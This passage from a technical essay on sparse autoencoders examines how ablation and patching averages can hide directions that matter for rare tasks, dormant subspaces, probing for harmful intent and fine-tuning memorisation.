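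Delisle and Tan's ablations suggest one way this could happen. Replacing the value along GPT-2 small's first principal component with its overall mean raised cross-entropy from 3.929 to 4.728. Replacing it with the mean for the same token position, which keeps the very large value at the first position, raised cross-entropy only to 3.933. In Gemma-2-2B, using the overall mean raised it from 3.004 to 3.188, and using the position means raised it to 3.007. Almost all of the damage in these two models therefore came from disturbing a regular difference between positions, not from losing anything specific to the text. In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, about three-quarters of the damage remained with the position means.

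Deng and colleagues identify their component with the top principal components and outlier dimensions, so the same effect could account for part of the 7.5. Repeating their ablations with position means would show how large that part is. It would also show whether ablating the 787 latents did less harm because other latents carry the same information or because the ablation left the extreme values largely in place.

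### Averages over ordinary text

A direction may be essential for a task that ordinary text rarely requires. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, summarized in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), found a class of such representations in Claude models.

The experimenters used a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they computed how small changes in the activation affect the final layer at the current token and all later ones, and averaged the matrix of derivatives over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying this average by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average, moving the activation along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later. Typically around 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they never account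 for more than 10 percent of the variance of the activations.

The experimenters removed the activation's projections onto the ten most active directions at each token, across a band of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They spared the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to target reasoning instead of the immediate output. The ablation disturbed next-token prediction much less at most positions in ordinary text than on questions that need two steps, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The intact model answered almost all of these questions correctly, but it got almost none right when the ablation covered the most layers.

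Among 14 tasks, the ablation barely changed scores on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Scores on translation, summarization and completing analogies fell well below those of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores on math problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because it could read intermediate results from its own text.

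The same signal can also matter for one output and not for another. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped the activation's components along the "Spanish" and "French" directions while the model read a question about it. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The language signal was active in all three cases. Measuring the effect of ablation only on continuations would suggest that the model doesn't use it.

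These experiments did not test whether an SAE preserves the directions. Because the directions account for little of the variance, losing them would add little to the squared error that an SAE is trained to minimize. The experiments also removed many directions at once, chosen separately for each token and over many layers, so the results are not values of A for a fixed u. Sparing the most likely next tokens may also have reduced the damage on ordinary text. That is less able to explain the contrast between tasks, because the same rule applied to all of them.

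Averages can mislead in the same way when researchers compare whole SAEs. Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs, which use the extra loss term described earlier, are an example. Let each row of X be one token's activation, and let K_X be the matrix that turns any list of target values into the predictions of a ridge regression fitted to X. The training objective, for a fixed average number of active latents, is

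L = α‖X − X̂‖²/‖X‖² + γ‖(K_X − K_X̂)Y‖²/‖K_X Y‖²

where α and γ are weights and Y contains randomly chosen targets. The first term, the ordinary squared error, is still necessary because rotating the activations would leave the second at zero.

The second term limits how much any one direction can contribute to the loss. In the simplified compressor described earlier, omitting a direction with variance v adds v to the squared error, but only (v/(v + τ))² to the second term, where τ is the strength of the ridge penalty. With τ = 1, omitting directions with variances of 100 and 10 adds 0.98 and 0.83 to the second term, compared with 100 and 10 to the squared error. Omitting the higher-variance direction still adds more to the second term, but the difference is much smaller.

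Deshpande inserted three decoder-preserving SAEs into GPT-2 small and compared each with an ordinary SAE trained from the same random starting values on the same data. On web text, the decoder-preserving SAEs had 0.974 to 0.991 times the KL divergence of their ordinary counterparts, below the preset limit of 1.01. But on 2,048 indirect-object prompts, they were 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points less accurate than their counterparts. The original model got 99.7 percent of these prompts right. Someone choosing by average divergence would therefore have picked the less accurate SAE for this task in all three pairs, though the differences are small and come from one layer of one model.

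### Dormant directions

If s hardly varies on the test data, mean ablation barely changes the activation, so A is close to zero no matter how sensitive the model is to changes along u. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls such a direction dormant if moving the activation along it would affect the output. The paper shows how dormant directions can mislead researchers who use patching, which replaces the value along a direction with the value from another input.

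The problem arises when the patched direction combines a dormant direction with a disconnected one, along which the activation varies but which has no effect on the output. Let an activation be (a, b), where a is the disconnected part and b is the dormant part. The activation is (−1, 0) on one input and (1, 0) on another. The output depends only on b, so it is the same for both. Patching the first activation along v = (1, 1)/√2, using the value from the second, changes the projection from −1/√2 to 1/√2. This moves the activation by (1, 1) to (0, 1). The dormant part is now 1, so the output changes. Patching along either part alone would not have changed the output, and neither would replacing the whole activation with the second one.

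*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites the size of this effect in the original experiments on a language model. Patching a direction of this kind in an MLP block reduced the difference between two logits by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole block increased it by 8 percent. The displacement is never longer than the natural difference between the two inputs, so checking its length would not reveal the problem. The original paper argues that directions in the residual stream, where researchers often use SAEs, are less prone to this problem.

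An SAE can disturb a dormant direction through latents that overlap with it. Suppose s has a standard deviation of 0.01 and f is 0.5, so A is 0.000025 nats. If errors from other latents add independent noise along u with a standard deviation of 0.5, then V is 2,500 and the SAE's values increase the model's loss by about 0.06 nats. The correlation is only 0.02, which together with such a small A would normally suggest negligible damage, but the gain of about 50 indicates a problem. For a direction with very little variance, the absolute squared error is more informative than r.

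### Signals that matter to an observer

Some people read a model's activations to monitor it or find out what it has memorized. A signal can be valuable for these purposes even if the model hardly uses it.

The unembedding matrix maps some directions to almost zero. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues that a signal along such a direction could matter to the model's computation but barely show up in tests of its output. However, the argument covers only the direct path to the logits and leaves out the final normalization. If later layers convert the signal into one that the unembedding matrix maps to the logits, ablating it before those layers will change the output. A signal with no effect by any route doesn't contribute to the predictions on the text tested, though an observer may still be able to read it from the activations.

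In 2025, researchers trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Probes trained on an SAE's reconstructions did worse on prompts from new sources than probes trained on the original activations. This suggests that the SAE had discarded information useful for detecting harmful intent, whether or not the model used it.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* looked for a different signal, evidence that a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. It split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, and trained detectors on each part. In Pythia models, detection was weaker from the reconstruction than from the full activation, but detectors trained on the error recovered much of the missing signal. Detection was better from the error than from the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, across six model families. Differences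 in document length, vocabulary and activation size did not explain the pattern. Deleting SAE latents to make a model forget its training data could therefore leave the evidence in the error, which the latents don't capture.

A simple probe cannot always find such a signal. In a small experiment with models fine-tuned on math problems, *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained probes on the residual stream to tell training examples from unseen ones. Depending on the layer, the probes ranked a training example above an unseen one 30 to 55 percent of the time, about the same as before fine-tuning. A method based on the model's loss did so 61 percent of the time, so the output gave more evidence than the probes here.

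An SAE built to explain a model's computation isn't necessarily faulty if it loses a signal that a probe can read. Activations contain many such signals that the model doesn't use, and latents that represent them aren't available for the signals the model does use. The model's concepts may also differ slightly from the categories in a labeled dataset. Suppose the model represents a concept that has a correlation of 0.98 with the labels for harmful intent. A probe on the original activations can use other information to predict the labels more accurately. An SAE that keeps only the model's concept will score lower, even though it describes the model correctly. Predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, would be a fairer test of this SAE than predicting the labels.

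Deshpande's results support treating these as separate goals. The loss term that preserved more readable information came with lower accuracy on the indirect-object task. It didn't make concepts easier to find in individual latents either. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents scored 0.4 percentage points lower with the extra term, on a ranking measure averaged over 60 groups of concepts.

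This defense applies only if the model doesn't use the missing signal. A small A on general text doesn't show this, because the signal could have a backup or matter only for a rare task. The defense also doesn't help someone who uses the SAE to detect harmful intent or remove memorized data, since those uses require the signal itself.
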